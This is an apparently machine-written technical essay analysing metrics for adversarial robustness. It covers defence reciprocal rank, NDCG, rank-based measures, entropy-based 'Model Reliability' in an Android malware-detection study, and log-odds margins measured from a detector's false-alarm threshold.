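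NDCG depends heavily on how relevance falls from one class to the next. For the FGSM picture, Brama and colleagues report a first-place score of 0.977, compared with 0.8 on the simplified grades. Using the clean probabilities as grades would give 0.37 / 0.62, or about 0.60. The attack made the classifier predict the wrong breed, but someone who saw only the 0.977 might conclude that it had hardly any effect. The metric deliberately gives high scores to wrong labels that are close to the right one, as miniature and toy poodles are, so it can't be used as a measure of accuracy.

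NDCG is weaker at the lower positions. On the clean photograph, the two poodle classes hold 0.99 of the probability and all the other classes share the remaining 0.01, so the order of the third, fourth and fifth classes depends on very small differences. Those three classes still contribute about 27% of the ideal score in the simplified calculation. An attack could lower NDCG by rearranging them without affecting anything a user would notice. A shorter cut-off reduces this problem but discards information about the rest of the list.

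The simplified NDCG would also not reflect the partial effect that DRR measures at rank 1. If an attack lowered "toy poodle" from 0.62 to 0.51 without changing the order of the classes, this NDCG would stay at 1, while DRR would fall from 0.81 to 0.755.

### Whose idea of similarity?

Taking relevance from the classifier requires no extra labels, but any mistaken associations the classifier has learned become part of the standard. If it has learned to associate snowmobiles with dogs because both appear in snow, "snowmobile" will count as a small error on a photograph of a dog.

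Mopuri, Shaj and Babu (2020), in *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"*, tried two other sources of similarity, one of which was WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. They counted an attack as successful only if the similarity between the old and new labels fell below a threshold of 0.7. A change from a dog to a vehicle would count, but a change between dog breeds might not. The drawback is that words with similar meanings don't always name things that look alike.

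Their other measure compared the weights that the classifier's last layer uses to recognise each class. If two classes have similar weights, the network uses similar features to recognise both. Like the NDCG-based metric, this measure relies on the classifier, but it gives one fixed similarity for each pair of classes instead of a new list for each picture. The similarities agreed closely across the four networks that Mopuri and colleagues tested. This is some evidence that they aren't peculiar to one network, though all four were trained on the same set of pictures and could share its biases.

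### Earlier rank metrics and what they found

Before Brama and colleagues' work, *FDA* (Ganeshan, Vivek and Babu, 2019) proposed two rank-based metrics that make the same distinction as DRR and NDCG. "Old label's new rank" is the original answer's position after the attack, and "new label's old rank" is the new top answer's position before it. Higher values of either metric mean more damage, and the averages cover only pictures whose label the attack changed.

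They compared four attacks on the image classifier VGG-16, all with the same limit on pixel changes and the same number of steps. Three were versions of projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats small FGSM-like steps. The first raised the classifier's error on its original answer, the second widened the gap between the original answer and the highest-scoring other class, and the third aimed for the class originally rated least likely. The fourth was their own attack, FDA, which disrupts the network's internal features. The fooling rate is the share of images whose label changed.

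| Attack on VGG-16 | Fooling rate | Old label's new rank | New label's old rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, against the original answer | 99.9% | 308 | 57 |
| PGD, strongest rival | 99.9% | 29 | 6 |
| PGD, least likely class | 93.8% | 218 | 540 |
| FDA | 97.8% | 455 | 433 |

The first two attacks have identical fooling rates, but one pushes the original answer about ten times further down the list. A single measure of damage isn't enough to compare the first and third attacks, because the third produces far stranger new answers while the first pushes the original one further down. The contrast is sharper on another network, ResNet-152. With the least-likely version, the new answer's average rank before the attack was 594, but the original answer fell to only 90. With the version against the original answer, the new answer's average rank before the attack was 21, and the original answer fell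 to 247.

Much of this follows from each attack's objective. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack*, explain it with a three-class classifier that assigns probabilities of 0.64, 0.29 and 0.07, where the first class is the true one. The table shows which way three attack objectives push each class's logit.

| Objective | True class | Strongest rival | Third class |
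|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error (cross-entropy) | −0.36 | +0.29 | +0.07 |
| Gap to the strongest rival | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Zhang and colleagues' relative cross-entropy | −0.66 | +0.33 | +0.33 |

The second objective raises only the highest-scoring wrong class. This changes the label fastest but does little to lift other classes above the true one. The third raises all the wrong classes equally, so the true class falls further in the ranking. Zhang and colleagues designed it for that purpose and report that it demotes the true class much more than the usual objectives do.

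A rank metric therefore partly measures the attacker's goal. The clearest example is DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that alters the label. When Mopuri and colleagues ran it on 10,000 pictures that the networks had classified correctly, it never pushed the original label below third place, and it almost always just swapped the top two. They also calculated the share of pictures on which each attack pushed the original label out of the top K, for several values of K. They summarised the results as an area under a curve. On VGG-19, the network that Brama and colleagues later used, PGD scored 0.68 and DeepFool 0.02.

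DeepFool stops once it has crossed the nearest boundary, and its strength is that it makes only small changes. On a picture where it swaps the top two classes, DRR would be between 0.333 and 0.5, the highest range possible for a wrong answer. This high DRR doesn't mean that a network is safer against DeepFool. Comparing DRR across attacks makes sense only alongside each attack's objective and the size of the change it made. Comparing classifiers under one fixed attack is more reliable, because the attacker's aim is the same for all of them.

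There is some evidence that an attack's effect on rank carries over to other networks. Zhang and colleagues created attacked pictures on one network and tested them on others. Attacks that pushed the true class further down the ranking on the first network tended to do so on the others too, though the effect was much weaker. With small steps, the true class's average rank on the other networks was only about 15 out of 1,000 after 20 rounds.

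Unlike these raw ranks, DRR shows little or no difference between pictures whose true class has fallen far down the ranking. At k = 5, pictures with the true class at rank 29 and rank 308 both score zero. Even without a cut-off, their scores would be at most 0.034 and 0.003. However, a few extreme values can dominate an average of raw ranks. If 99 pictures have the true class in second place and one has it in thousandth place, the mean rank is about 12.

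Unlike the earlier metrics, DRR takes into account the probability of the true class. The rank that Zhang and colleagues report and the top-K measure of Mopuri and colleagues can both include failed attacks, but a failed attack leaves the true class at rank 1, however little confidence the model still has in it. DRR scores for images from failed attacks can vary from just above 0.5 to 1.

### The ImageNet test

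Brama and colleagues compared five attacks on a pretrained VGG19 network, using pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They also tested three kinds of defence. They compared DRR and NDCG with two standard measures, top-1 accuracy (the share of pictures whose true class is ranked first) and top-5 accuracy (the share whose true class is ranked in the first five).

The comparison of attacks excluded failed attacks, so top-1 accuracy was zero throughout. Top-5 accuracy can show whether an attack pushed the true class out of the top five, but it treats second and fifth place alike. DRR distinguishes those positions, and NDCG also accounts for which classes moved up. Brama and colleagues conclude that their metrics show "superior informativeness and distinctiveness".

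Part of that advantage is expected, because a metric with many possible values will nearly always separate groups that a yes-or-no measure treats as equal. The greater damage from targeted attacks is more persuasive, because the class they aim at may have little to do with the picture. This is a reasonable check that the metrics respond to a known kind of damage, but it doesn't establish how large a difference in DRR would matter to someone using the classifier.

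Sample size also limits how finely the attacks can be ranked. With about 550 pictures per attack, a top-5 accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about four percentage points. If the class scores add up to one, DRR on wrongly labelled pictures lies between 0 and 0.5, so the margin of error for its mean is at most about 0.02. Differences between two attacks that are smaller than these margins could be due to chance.

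In their experiments, Brama and colleagues used linearly normalised logits for P, rather than softmax probabilities as in the poodle example. The bands for each rank exist only if the scores are never negative and add up to one. If the rescaling sets the lowest score to 0 and the highest to 1, a true class in second place could have a score of 0.9 and a DRR of 0.633, which is in the band for correct answers. If the scores do add up to one across a thousand classes, each may be so small that DRR reflects little besides rank. DRR values based on normalised logits are therefore not comparable with those based on softmax probabilities.

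### What the test says about failed attacks

In the comparison of attacks, the true class ranked second or lower for every attacked image, so no image scored in the upper half of the DRR scale, where a near miss would fall.

Only the defences provide evidence from that range. A successful defence returns the true class to first place on a picture that had fooled the classifier. This is a full recovery under top-1 accuracy, but DRR also depends on how much confidence was restored. If the toy poodle returned to first place with a probability of 0.45, its DRR would be 0.725, compared with 0.81 before the attack.

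Such a picture resembles a near miss because its final label is right but its confidence has fallen. However, the attack had succeeded on it against the undefended network, so it may be easier to attack than a picture on which the attack failed from the start. Its final score also reflects the defence. A defence that alters pictures before classifying them might lower confidence on clean pictures too. If it reduced the clean poodle's probability from 0.62 to 0.52, DRR would fall by 0.05 even without an attack. The right baseline for a recovered picture is therefore the clean picture after the same defence.

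Brama and colleagues acknowledge that the metrics do not assess the risk from unknown attacks. If a defence has a high mean DRR against five attacks, a sixth could still push the true class off the list, especially if it was designed with that defence in mind. Accuracy under attack has the same limitation, but it is easier to forget with DRR because a score of 0.9 can look like a measure of a classifier's general safety margin.

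### Why averages can mislead

Search researchers have argued for years about whether to average reciprocal ranks. Critics object that the steps between ranks aren't equal. Moving from first place to second lowers the score by 0.5, and moving from second to hundredth lowers it by 0.49, but nothing about a list of search results makes these losses equally bad. *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation* (2021), a study of measurement scales in search evaluation, reports that the researcher Norbert Fuhr firmly opposed calculating mean reciprocal rank for this reason.

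*MS MARCO* (2021), an account of a widely used set of search benchmarks, summarises both sides of the debate over averaging reciprocal ranks. Critics of the mean recommend the median instead. The researcher Sakai replied that their argument would rule out many other search metrics, many of which are useful in practice even without a full theoretical justification. *MS MARCO* accepts that the objection is valid, though the MS MARCO leaderboard used mean reciprocal rank as its main measure.

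DRR has the same problem, and it can change a conclusion. Suppose two classifiers face the same attack on ten pictures. Classifier A still ranks the true class first on four of them, with a probability of 1, but loses it from the top five on the other six. Classifier B ranks the true class second on all ten, with a probability just under 0.5.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures labelled correctly | 4 | 0 |
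| Mean DRR | 0.40 | just under 0.50 |
| Median DRR | 0 | just under 0.50 |

B has the higher mean, although it got every picture wrong. For a single picture, a correct answer always has a higher DRR than a wrong one, but a higher mean DRR doesn't guarantee more correct answers. The median doesn't help here either. It is more informative to count how many pictures have the true class at each rank and then compare probabilities within each rank. Here, that would show A's four correct answers and B's ten narrow errors.

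Later uses of DRR are rare. The clearest example is *MaMaDroid2.0*, an Android study in which Berger and colleagues calculated DRR alongside the detection rate and the gap between the two class probabilities. They warn that a lower DRR does not necessarily mean a less effective model. In their tests, the model with the higher DRR under the stronger attacks gave both classes probabilities close to 0.5, and they preferred a different model. Their detector had only two classes, so the true class could never rank below second.

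## Applying defence reciprocal rank to a two-class malware detector

*MAMADROID* (Mariconti, Onwuzurike and colleagues, 2016) presented a detector that classifies Android apps by their behaviour. It finds which function calls can follow which others in an app's code, and how often each kind of call leads to each other kind. These frequencies form a Markov chain, a table of the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, and a classifier learns which tables are typical of malware.

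In *MaMaDroid2.0*, a team that included Mariconti attacked this detector and scored the results with DRR. They used about 73,000 benign apps and 6,000 malicious ones, a ratio of roughly twelve to one. They tested six models. Three came from the original detector: a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and two nearest-neighbour classifiers, which consult the one or three closest training examples. The team added a five-neighbour version, a single decision tree and AdaBoost, which trains simple classifiers in sequence, each focusing on the examples earlier ones got wrong, and combines their weighted votes.

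For each model they used five-fold cross-validation, splitting the apps into five parts, training on four and testing on the fifth, and repeating this until every part had served as the test set. Each of their three attacks changes a malicious app's control flow graph to make the app look benign. The detector takes its features from this graph, which maps the app's possible calls. They measured the detection rate, DRR and Model Reliability, which is higher when a model's probabilities are closer to 0 or 1.

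The attacks worked. *Breaking the structure of MaMaDroid* (Berger, Dvir and colleagues, 2023), a later journal article by the same team, reports that they cut the detection rate of most models to less than 10%. The team also built an improved detector that combines the control flow graph with other features of the app. The article reports a detection rate of about 80% for this detector, whereas the 2022 paper reported more than 90%. It is harder to tell whether DRR and Model Reliability revealed anything about the six models that the detection rate had not.

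### The formula with two classes

The two-class relations below follow from the DRR formula by simple algebra. They are not findings of *MaMaDroid2.0* or of Brama and colleagues.

Take a malicious app and let P be the probability that the model gives to "malicious". The model gives 1 − P to "benign". If P is above 0.5, the true class ranks first, and if P is below 0.5, it ranks second. The formula then becomes:

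DRR = (1 + P) / 2 if P is above 0.5

DRR = (1 + P) / 3 if P is below 0.5

A correct answer therefore scores between 0.75 and 1, and a wrong one between 0.333 and 0.5.

| Probability of "malicious" | Verdict | DRR |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | detected | 1.000 |
| 0.90 | detected | 0.950 |
| 0.52 | detected | 0.760 |
| 0.48 | missed | 0.493 |
| 0.10 | missed | 0.367 |
| 0.00 | missed | 0.333 |

The verdicts assume that the model flags an app at a threshold of 0.5. With a higher threshold, the model could miss an app even though it ranks "malicious" first and the app scores above 0.75.

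DRR jumps by 0.25 at P = 0.5. In the table, a fall in probability from 0.90 to 0.52 lowers DRR by 0.19, and a fall from 0.48 to 0.10 lowers it by 0.127. The much smaller fall from 0.52 to 0.48 lowers it by 0.267, more than either of the larger falls. Most of that drop comes from the change of label, which is already counted in the detection rate.

The score also never reaches zero, because the true class can't fall below second place. Even a model that classifies a malicious app as harmless with full confidence scores 0.333. A mean DRR of 0.37 is therefore barely above the lowest possible value, though a reader used to scores that start at zero could easily mistake it for modest but real resistance.

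Brama and colleagues say that their metrics are particularly valuable where there are many categories with overlapping features, such as types of dog or vehicle. A two-class malware detector has no such categories, so the rank gives only the verdict, and any information DRR adds to the detection rate must come from P.

DRR can still add information. In the ten-file example from the start, every file has a clean DRR of 0.95. Attack B lowers all ten scores to 0.52 without any evasions and reduces the mean DRR by 0.19. Attack C gets one file through at 0.49, leaves the others unchanged, and reduces the mean DRR by 0.045. B is therefore about four times as damaging as C when measured by DRR, but about nine times as damaging when measured by the mean fall in probability. The ratios differ because the jump gives extra weight to the one file that escaped.

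### What goes into the mean

Evaluators normally report DRR as a mean over many apps. With two classes, that mean depends on the detection rate d, the average malware probability H among detected apps, and the average malware probability M among missed apps.

mean DRR = d × (1 + H) / 2 + (1 − d) × (1 + M) / 3

H lies between 0.5 and 1, and M between 0 and 0.5. Mean DRR can fall because the model misses more apps, or because scores drop on the apps it still detects or on those it misses. Only a fall in H reflects near misses.

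The three quantities can offset one another, so mean DRR alone is a poor guide to how many apps a model caught. A model with a mean of 0.51 has a detection rate of only 2% if it gives its detected apps a probability of 1 and its missed apps almost 0.5, but about 42% if it gives its detected apps just over 0.5 and its missed apps 0. Any rate in between is also possible.

### When every probability is 0 or 1

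The decision tree in *MaMaDroid2.0* gave only probabilities of 0 or 1. Every app it detected had a DRR of 1 and every app it missed had a DRR of 1/3. Setting H to 1 and M to 0 gives:

mean DRR = 1/3 + (2/3) × detection rate

The relation can be checked against the published figures. The tree detected 0.84 of the malicious apps without an attack, and 0.27, 0.07 and 0.05 under the three attacks. The relation converts these rates to mean DRRs of 0.89, 0.51, 0.38 and 0.37, which are close to the ranges the researchers report. The match is only approximate because the paper is inconsistent about the tree's DRR without an attack and about how far it fell.

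The check also shows that the researchers did not use a cut-off that denies credit for second place. With such a cut-off, the tree's mean DRR would have equalled its detection rate, and the strongest attack would have reduced it to 0.05.

For this model, DRR is the detection rate on a different scale and adds no information, because the tree never gives a detected app a lower score. The change of scale also makes the damage look smaller. From clean apps to the strongest attack, the detection rate fell by 94% of its original value, while the calculated DRR fell by 59%.

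The same relation holds exactly for a nearest-neighbour classifier that consults one example, since its probabilities are also 0 or 1. Consulting more neighbours gives DRR a little to work with. If each neighbour has an equal vote, the possible values for a malicious app are:

| Neighbours consulted | Possible DRR when missed | Possible DRR when detected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.333, 0.444 | 0.833, 1 |
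| 5 | 0.333, 0.400, 0.467 | 0.800, 0.900, 1 |

With three neighbours, the only possible near miss lowers DRR from 1 to 0.833. Of the three tree-based and three neighbour-based models, the random forest is best able to show gradual weakening without large gaps in the scale, because it averages many trees.

### When every probability is near one half

AdaBoost behaved in the opposite way. It gave "malicious" and "benign" probabilities close to 0.5, whichever it chose. A detected app therefore had a DRR of about 0.75 and a missed app about 0.5, so:

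mean DRR ≈ 0.5 + 0.25 × detection rate

This is again a straight line, but it starts higher and rises more slowly than the tree's. The table applies both relations to the tree's detection rates. The last column therefore shows values for a hypothetical model with the same verdicts as the tree, not AdaBoost's own results.

| Apps | Detection rate | Mean DRR, probabilities of 0 or 1 | Mean DRR, probabilities near 0.5 |
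|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Weakest attack | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Middle attack | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Strongest attack | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.51 |

The two models in this table flag the same number of apps in every row, but the one with probabilities of 0 or 1 has the higher DRR on clean apps and the lower DRR under every attack. Their mean DRRs are equal, at 0.6, when the detection rate is 40%. At higher detection rates, extreme probabilities raise the mean because most of the answers are right, and at lower rates they reduce it because most are wrong.

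This explains why AdaBoost had a higher DRR than the decision tree under the stronger attacks, a result the researchers called surprising. AdaBoost could have had the higher DRR even if it detected fewer apps than the tree. If it had missed every app, its mean DRR would still have been about 0.5, compared with 0.38 for a tree that catches 7% of them. Even under the weakest attack, where the tree caught 27%, AdaBoost needed to catch only a little over 5% to match the tree's DRR.

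The comparison depends little on resistance to attack, as an extreme case shows. A detector that ignores the app and always gives "malicious" a probability of 0.49 never detects anything, and no attack can affect it. Its mean DRR is still 0.497, higher than that of any tree that outputs only probabilities of 0 or 1 and detects fewer than about 24% of malicious apps.

The algebra supports the researchers' warning against treating a lower DRR as a sign of a worse model. It shows that when most attacked apps evade detection, a model gets a higher mean DRR by making low-confidence predictions for every app.

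AdaBoost's higher DRR could reflect a real advantage, because an app that AdaBoost misses at 0.49 may be easier for the defender to recover than one that the tree misses at 0. Lowering AdaBoost's threshold to 0.48 would catch the first app, but catching the second would require a threshold that flags every app.

Whether the lower threshold helps depends on how AdaBoost scores the benign apps. If it gives most of them 0.40, the lower threshold would recover some of the 6,000 malicious apps with few false alarms. If it gives most of them 0.485, the same threshold would also flag most of the 73,000 benign apps. The mean DRR of the malicious apps is identical in both cases, so the defender can't use it to determine which one applies.

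### Why AdaBoost gives such probabilities

This kind of model is known to produce probabilities near 0.5, which do not necessarily mean that it can barely tell the two classes apart. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2012), in *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting*, tested AdaBoost on eight two-class problems, including letter recognition, medical data and particle physics. With more rounds of training, the predicted values moved away from 0 and 1 and collected on either side of the decision boundary. After 1,024 rounds with decision trees, the values on seven of the eight problems did not approach 0 or 1.

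Their explanation, which draws on earlier work, is that AdaBoost reduces the margin on easy cases to move difficult cases near the boundary safely onto the right side. An easy case can therefore get a modest score even though the model would almost never misclassify it.

Another possible reason is how the software calculates probabilities, though *MaMaDroid2.0* does not name the software behind its results. The documentation for a widely used implementation, scikit-learn's *sklearn.ensemble.AdaBoostClassifier*, describes the class probabilities as a weighted mean over the simple classifiers in the series. By default, each of these is a tree with a single test. One test on one feature rarely separates malware from harmless apps cleanly, so an average over many such trees can easily stay close to the middle.

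AdaBoost's raw probabilities are poorly calibrated, meaning they don't match how often the model is right. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana corrected this by using separate data to fit a curve that converts each raw score into a more accurate probability. For boosted trees, two such methods reduced the squared error of the probabilities by about 13%. The fitted curve never reverses the order of two examples, so the probabilities spread out while the model's ability to separate the classes stays almost the same.

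That creates a problem for comparisons based on DRR. Suppose a developer stretches AdaBoost's scores away from 0.5 without moving any of them across it. Every verdict on clean and attacked apps would stay the same. But at the tree's detection rates, the mean DRR would move from the last column of the table towards the one before it. The clean value would rise, the attacked values would drop, and the gap between them could grow from 0.20 to as much as 0.53. The model would appear more vulnerable, even though the same apps evade it as before.

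Conversely, a developer who changed the tree's probabilities from 0 and 1 to 0.49 and 0.51 would raise its DRR under the strongest attack from 0.37 to about 0.51 without catching any more malware. Comparing mean DRR between two models therefore requires evidence that their probabilities mean the same thing, such as separate calibration checks of both models on clean and attacked apps. Comparing one fixed model before and after an attack avoids this problem because the conversion from raw score to probability does not change, though the jump at 0.5 still affects the result.

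### Model Reliability

The third measure in *MaMaDroid2.0* is one minus the mean entropy of the model's output. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the classes. With two classes, the entropy for one app is:

entropy = −P × log(P) − (1 − P) × log(1 − P)

It is zero when P is 0 or 1, and highest when P is 0.5. Model Reliability is 1 minus the average of this value over all the apps.

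The highest possible entropy depends on the base of the logarithm. SciPy, a common library for scientific computing, uses the natural logarithm by default, so users must specify base 2 to get entropy in bits. In bits, a probability of 0.5 has an entropy of 1, so the lowest possible reliability is 0. With the natural logarithm, the entropy is ln 2, or 0.693, so the lowest possible reliability is 1 − 0.693, or 0.307.

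The researchers don't state their units, but they report a reliability of 0.3 for AdaBoost, which matches the minimum in natural units. In bits, a reliability of 0.3 would correspond to probabilities of about 0.81 and 0.19 on every app, which would contradict their observation that AdaBoost's probabilities were close to 0.5. Natural units are therefore much more likely. If the researchers used them, 0.3 is the bottom of the scale, and a reader who assumed a scale from 0 to 1 would wrongly think that AdaBoost had kept almost a third of the possible reliability.

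Dividing the entropy by ln 2 before subtracting it from 1 would restore a scale from 0 to 1 and put AdaBoost at about 0. Entropy also changes so slowly near a probability of 0.5 that, in natural units, a model that gave every app 0.64 or 0.36 would still have a reliability that rounds to 0.3. AdaBoost's probabilities may therefore have varied more than this figure suggests, in which case the relation for probabilities near 0.5 is only a rough guide to its DRR.

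The name is more misleading than the scale, because entropy doesn't depend on the true class. The table gives both measures, in natural units, for four malicious apps.

| Probability of "malicious" | Verdict | DRR | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | detected | 0.995 | 0.944 |
| 0.51 | detected | 0.755 | 0.307 |
| 0.49 | missed | 0.497 | 0.307 |
| 0.01 | missed | 0.337 | 0.944 |

An attack that lowers an app's malware probability from 0.99 to 0.01 has fully succeeded, but the app's reliability is unchanged. The decision tree shows this across a whole test set, because its probabilities are always 0 or 1 and its reliability is therefore always 1. It scored 1 under the strongest attack even though it missed 95% of the apps.

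Even more oddly, the researchers describe the random forest as more reliable under attack than on clean data. The formula allows this. Suppose 70 of a forest's 100 trees vote "malicious" on a clean app and only 10 do so after the attack. The forest's answer goes from right to wrong and its DRR falls from 0.85 to 0.367, but its reliability rises from 0.389 to 0.675, an increase that measures how thoroughly the attack succeeded.

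*MaMaDroid2.0* cites *Ensemble selection based on classifier prediction confidence* (Nguyen, Luong and colleagues, 2020) for this measure, but the earlier paper used entropy more carefully. Nguyen, Luong and colleagues combined several classifiers and chose which to consult on each input. They treated low entropy as a sign that a classifier was confident in its answer, but not as proof that the answer was right. They set a separate credibility threshold for each classifier by minimising the number of wrong answers that the combined system gave on labelled training data. A classifier with a poor record therefore had to be more confident than one with a good record before its answer counted.

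Model Reliability keeps the entropy but drops the threshold, the part that depended on correct labels. It therefore measures how decisive a model is. This can be useful to know, but "decisiveness" would be a safer name.

### Do the three measures complete one another?

The researchers conclude that the detection rate, DRR and Model Reliability complete one another. For some models they do. Consider two hypothetical detectors, V and W, that each flag half of the attacked malicious apps:

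| | V | W |
|---|---|---|
| Probability on detected apps | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Probability on missed apps | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Detection rate | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Mean DRR | 0.658 | 0.658 |
| Model Reliability | 0.675 | 0.358 |

Model Reliability distinguishes the two detectors, but the detection rate and DRR can't, because W's weaker scores on the apps it detects offset its better scores on the apps it misses. When all detected apps share one score and all missed apps share another, as here, the three measures are enough to calculate both scores.

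Defence reciprocal rank (DRR) and Model Reliability add very little for the two models at the centre of the study's comparison. The tree's reliability is fixed at 1, and its DRR follows from its detection rate. AdaBoost's reliability stays near its minimum, and its DRR follows approximately from its detection rate. Either model's DRR therefore adds almost no information once the reader has the detection rate and the reliability. Model Reliability mainly shows which of two straight lines relates detection rate to DRR. It has some value as a warning, since a reader who sees reliabilities of 1 and 0.3 should know not to compare the two DRRs.

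In the study's other experiment, Berger and colleagues varied the proportion of benign apps in the training data and report that this reduced the models' detection rate, confidence and reliability by more than 40%. This is thin evidence for reporting all three measures, because they fell together, though they could still differ in detail.

Detection rate, mean DRR and reliability also don't measure false alarms when an evaluator computes them on malicious apps alone. A detector that flags every app with a probability of 1 scores 1 on all three, even though it raises a false alarm on all 73,000 benign apps. Finding these false alarms requires testing the detector on the benign apps too.

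The mean probabilities H and M give the information in DRR and Model Reliability more directly. For V, an evaluator would report a detection rate of 50%, with average malware probabilities of 0.90 on the detected apps and 0.10 on the missed ones. For W, the averages would be 0.70 and 0.40, so its detections are weaker and its misses are closer to the boundary. For the tree, H is 1 and M is 0 under every attack, which shows that its scores can't register a near miss.

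Like averages over successful attacks, H and M cover different apps before and after an attack. If the attack pushes the ten weakest detections across the boundary and leaves the rest unchanged, H rises even though no app is detected more confidently. Comparing the clean and attacked scores of only the apps that are still detected after the attack avoids this.

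## Measuring confidence from the detector's own threshold

With two classes, DRR drops abruptly at a probability of 0.5, but operators who limit false alarms often set the detection threshold elsewhere. It may be 0.87 on one detector and 0.004 on another. A metric has to measure from the detector's own threshold to show how close an attack came to evading detection.

### How a false-alarm limit becomes a threshold

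Harmless inputs usually far outnumber malicious ones, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce enough false alarms to make real detections hard to find. *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints* (Nguyen, Raff and colleagues, 2021) cites a ratio of about 80 harmless files on a network to each malicious one. At that ratio, a false-alarm rate of 1% produces 0.8 false alarms per malicious file. They report that production systems often require a rate of at most 0.1%, and preferably 0.001% or less.

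The same problem affects detectors of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will read. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a comparison of such detectors, 89% of one detector's alarms were real attacks when there were nine harmless inputs per attack, but only 7% were when there were 999. Staffing can also limit the acceptable false-alarm rate. *Transferable Cost-Aware Security Policy Implementation for Malware Detection Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses a rate of 5% and argues that organisations typically set the rate so that experts can examine every alert.

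The operator turns this limit, α, into a threshold by scoring a sample of harmless inputs:

t = the score that only a share α of the harmless inputs reach

With 1,000 harmless files and a limit of 1%, the threshold t is the tenth-highest score. It can take almost any value, depending on how the detector scores harmless inputs. The baseline model in *EMBER* (2018), a malware benchmark, needed a threshold of 0.871 to keep false alarms below 0.1%, and it detected about 93% of the malware. A detector that gives nearly every harmless input a score close to zero can use a far lower threshold without raising many false alarms.

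The threshold also depends on the sample used to set it. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set thresholds for jailbreak detectors so that at most 5% of curated harmless instructions would be flagged. One detector then flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the language model it was monitoring. Choosing the threshold on the test data hides this problem. Nguyen and colleagues found that this practice was standard in malware research and could put detection rates off by a relative 35% or more. An evaluator who wants to measure distance from the threshold should therefore set it beforehand, on separate data.

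### A detection that looks like a failure

Suppose a detector has a threshold of 0.004 and an attack lowers a malicious input's score from 0.9 to 0.05. The detector still flags the input, because 0.05 is more than twelve times the threshold. But "benign" now has a probability of 0.95 and ranks first, so DRR falls from 0.95 to 0.35, barely above the two-class minimum of 0.333. A reader who saw only the DRR would think the attack had succeeded almost completely.

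A high threshold causes the opposite error. At *EMBER*'s threshold of 0.871, a malicious file whose score falls from 0.99 to 0.80 evades the detector. Its DRR is still 0.90, which looks like a fairly secure detection.

The alternative is to measure how far the score lies above the threshold. Converting both to log-odds gives the margin:

log-odds(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

margin = log-odds(p) − log-odds(t)

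A positive margin means that the detector flags the input, and a negative one means that it misses it. In the example, the threshold has log-odds of −5.517:

clean margin = 2.197 + 5.517 = 7.71

attacked margin = −2.944 + 5.517 = 2.57

The attack removed 5.14 of the original 7.71 margin, or two thirds. It lowered the input's odds from about 2,240 times the threshold odds to 13 times.

The margin falls by two-thirds in log-odds but by 95% in plain probability, from 0.896 to 0.046. Both figures are correct, so an evaluator has to state which scale they used. Log-odds are usually better for a neural detector because they equal the difference between its two logits and separate the very small probabilities around a low threshold. Neither figure shows whether a smaller margin predicts later evasion.

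### Four alternatives to rank

The table applies several measures to three possible attacks on the same input, which starts at 0.9 with a threshold of 0.004.

| Score after attack | Verdict | DRR | Fall in probability | Margin left | Share of margin lost | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | flagged | 0.800 | 0.300 | 5.92 | 23% | 0.16 |
| 0.05 | flagged | 0.350 | 0.850 | 2.57 | 67% | 0.90 |
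| 0.003 | missed | 0.334 | 0.897 | −0.29 | 104% | 0.99 |

The **mean drop in true-class probability** is the average of the clean score minus the attacked score. It measures how much the attack lowered the detector's confidence in the right answer. It needs no threshold, which is convenient when different operators run the same detector at different settings. But without a threshold, it gives nearly the same value for the last two rows, although the detector caught one input and missed the other.

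The **log-odds margin** measures how far the detector's score can move before the verdict changes. It is the only measure in the table whose sign gives the verdict. Changing the threshold changes every margin, so a published margin is of little use without the threshold.

The **share of margin lost** shows how much of the original room the attack used up:

share lost = (clean margin − attacked margin) / clean margin

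Zero means no effect, 100% means the score has reached the threshold, and anything higher means evasion. The formula makes sense only for inputs that the detector flagged when clean, and it can give extreme values when the clean margin was tiny. Suppose one input's margin falls from 7.71 to 2.57 and another's from 0.10 to −0.10. Their shares are 67% and 200%, and the average of 133% would suggest the attack overwhelmed the detector. Dividing the total margin lost by the total clean margin instead gives 68%. In a larger sample, the median would also be less affected by a few extreme values.

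Unlike DRR, this share stays the same when two detectors' log-odds differ only by a constant factor. Suppose that a developer halves every log-odds value and resets the threshold at the same false-alarm rate. The clean score of 0.9 becomes 0.75, the attacked score of 0.05 becomes about 0.19, and the threshold of 0.004 becomes about 0.06. The verdicts and the two-thirds share don't change, but the drop in probability shrinks from 0.85 to 0.56, and the drop in DRR shrinks from 0.60 to 0.48. Stretching the scale unevenly would change the share too, so the share doesn't make all detectors comparable.

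Log-odds are infinite at scores of exactly 0 or 1, so evaluators have to cap the scores, and the cap affects the result. Capping at 0.999 gives log-odds of 6.9, while capping at 0.999999 gives 13.8. For a single decision tree that outputs only 0 and 1, the cap would determine the whole margin.

The **Brier score on attacks only** shows how far the scores are from full confidence in the right answer, with extra weight on large errors. The ordinary Brier score, as *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) defines it, is the mean squared difference between each predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0. For attacks the outcome is always 1, so the restricted version is:

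attack-only Brier score = mean of (1 − p)² over all attacks

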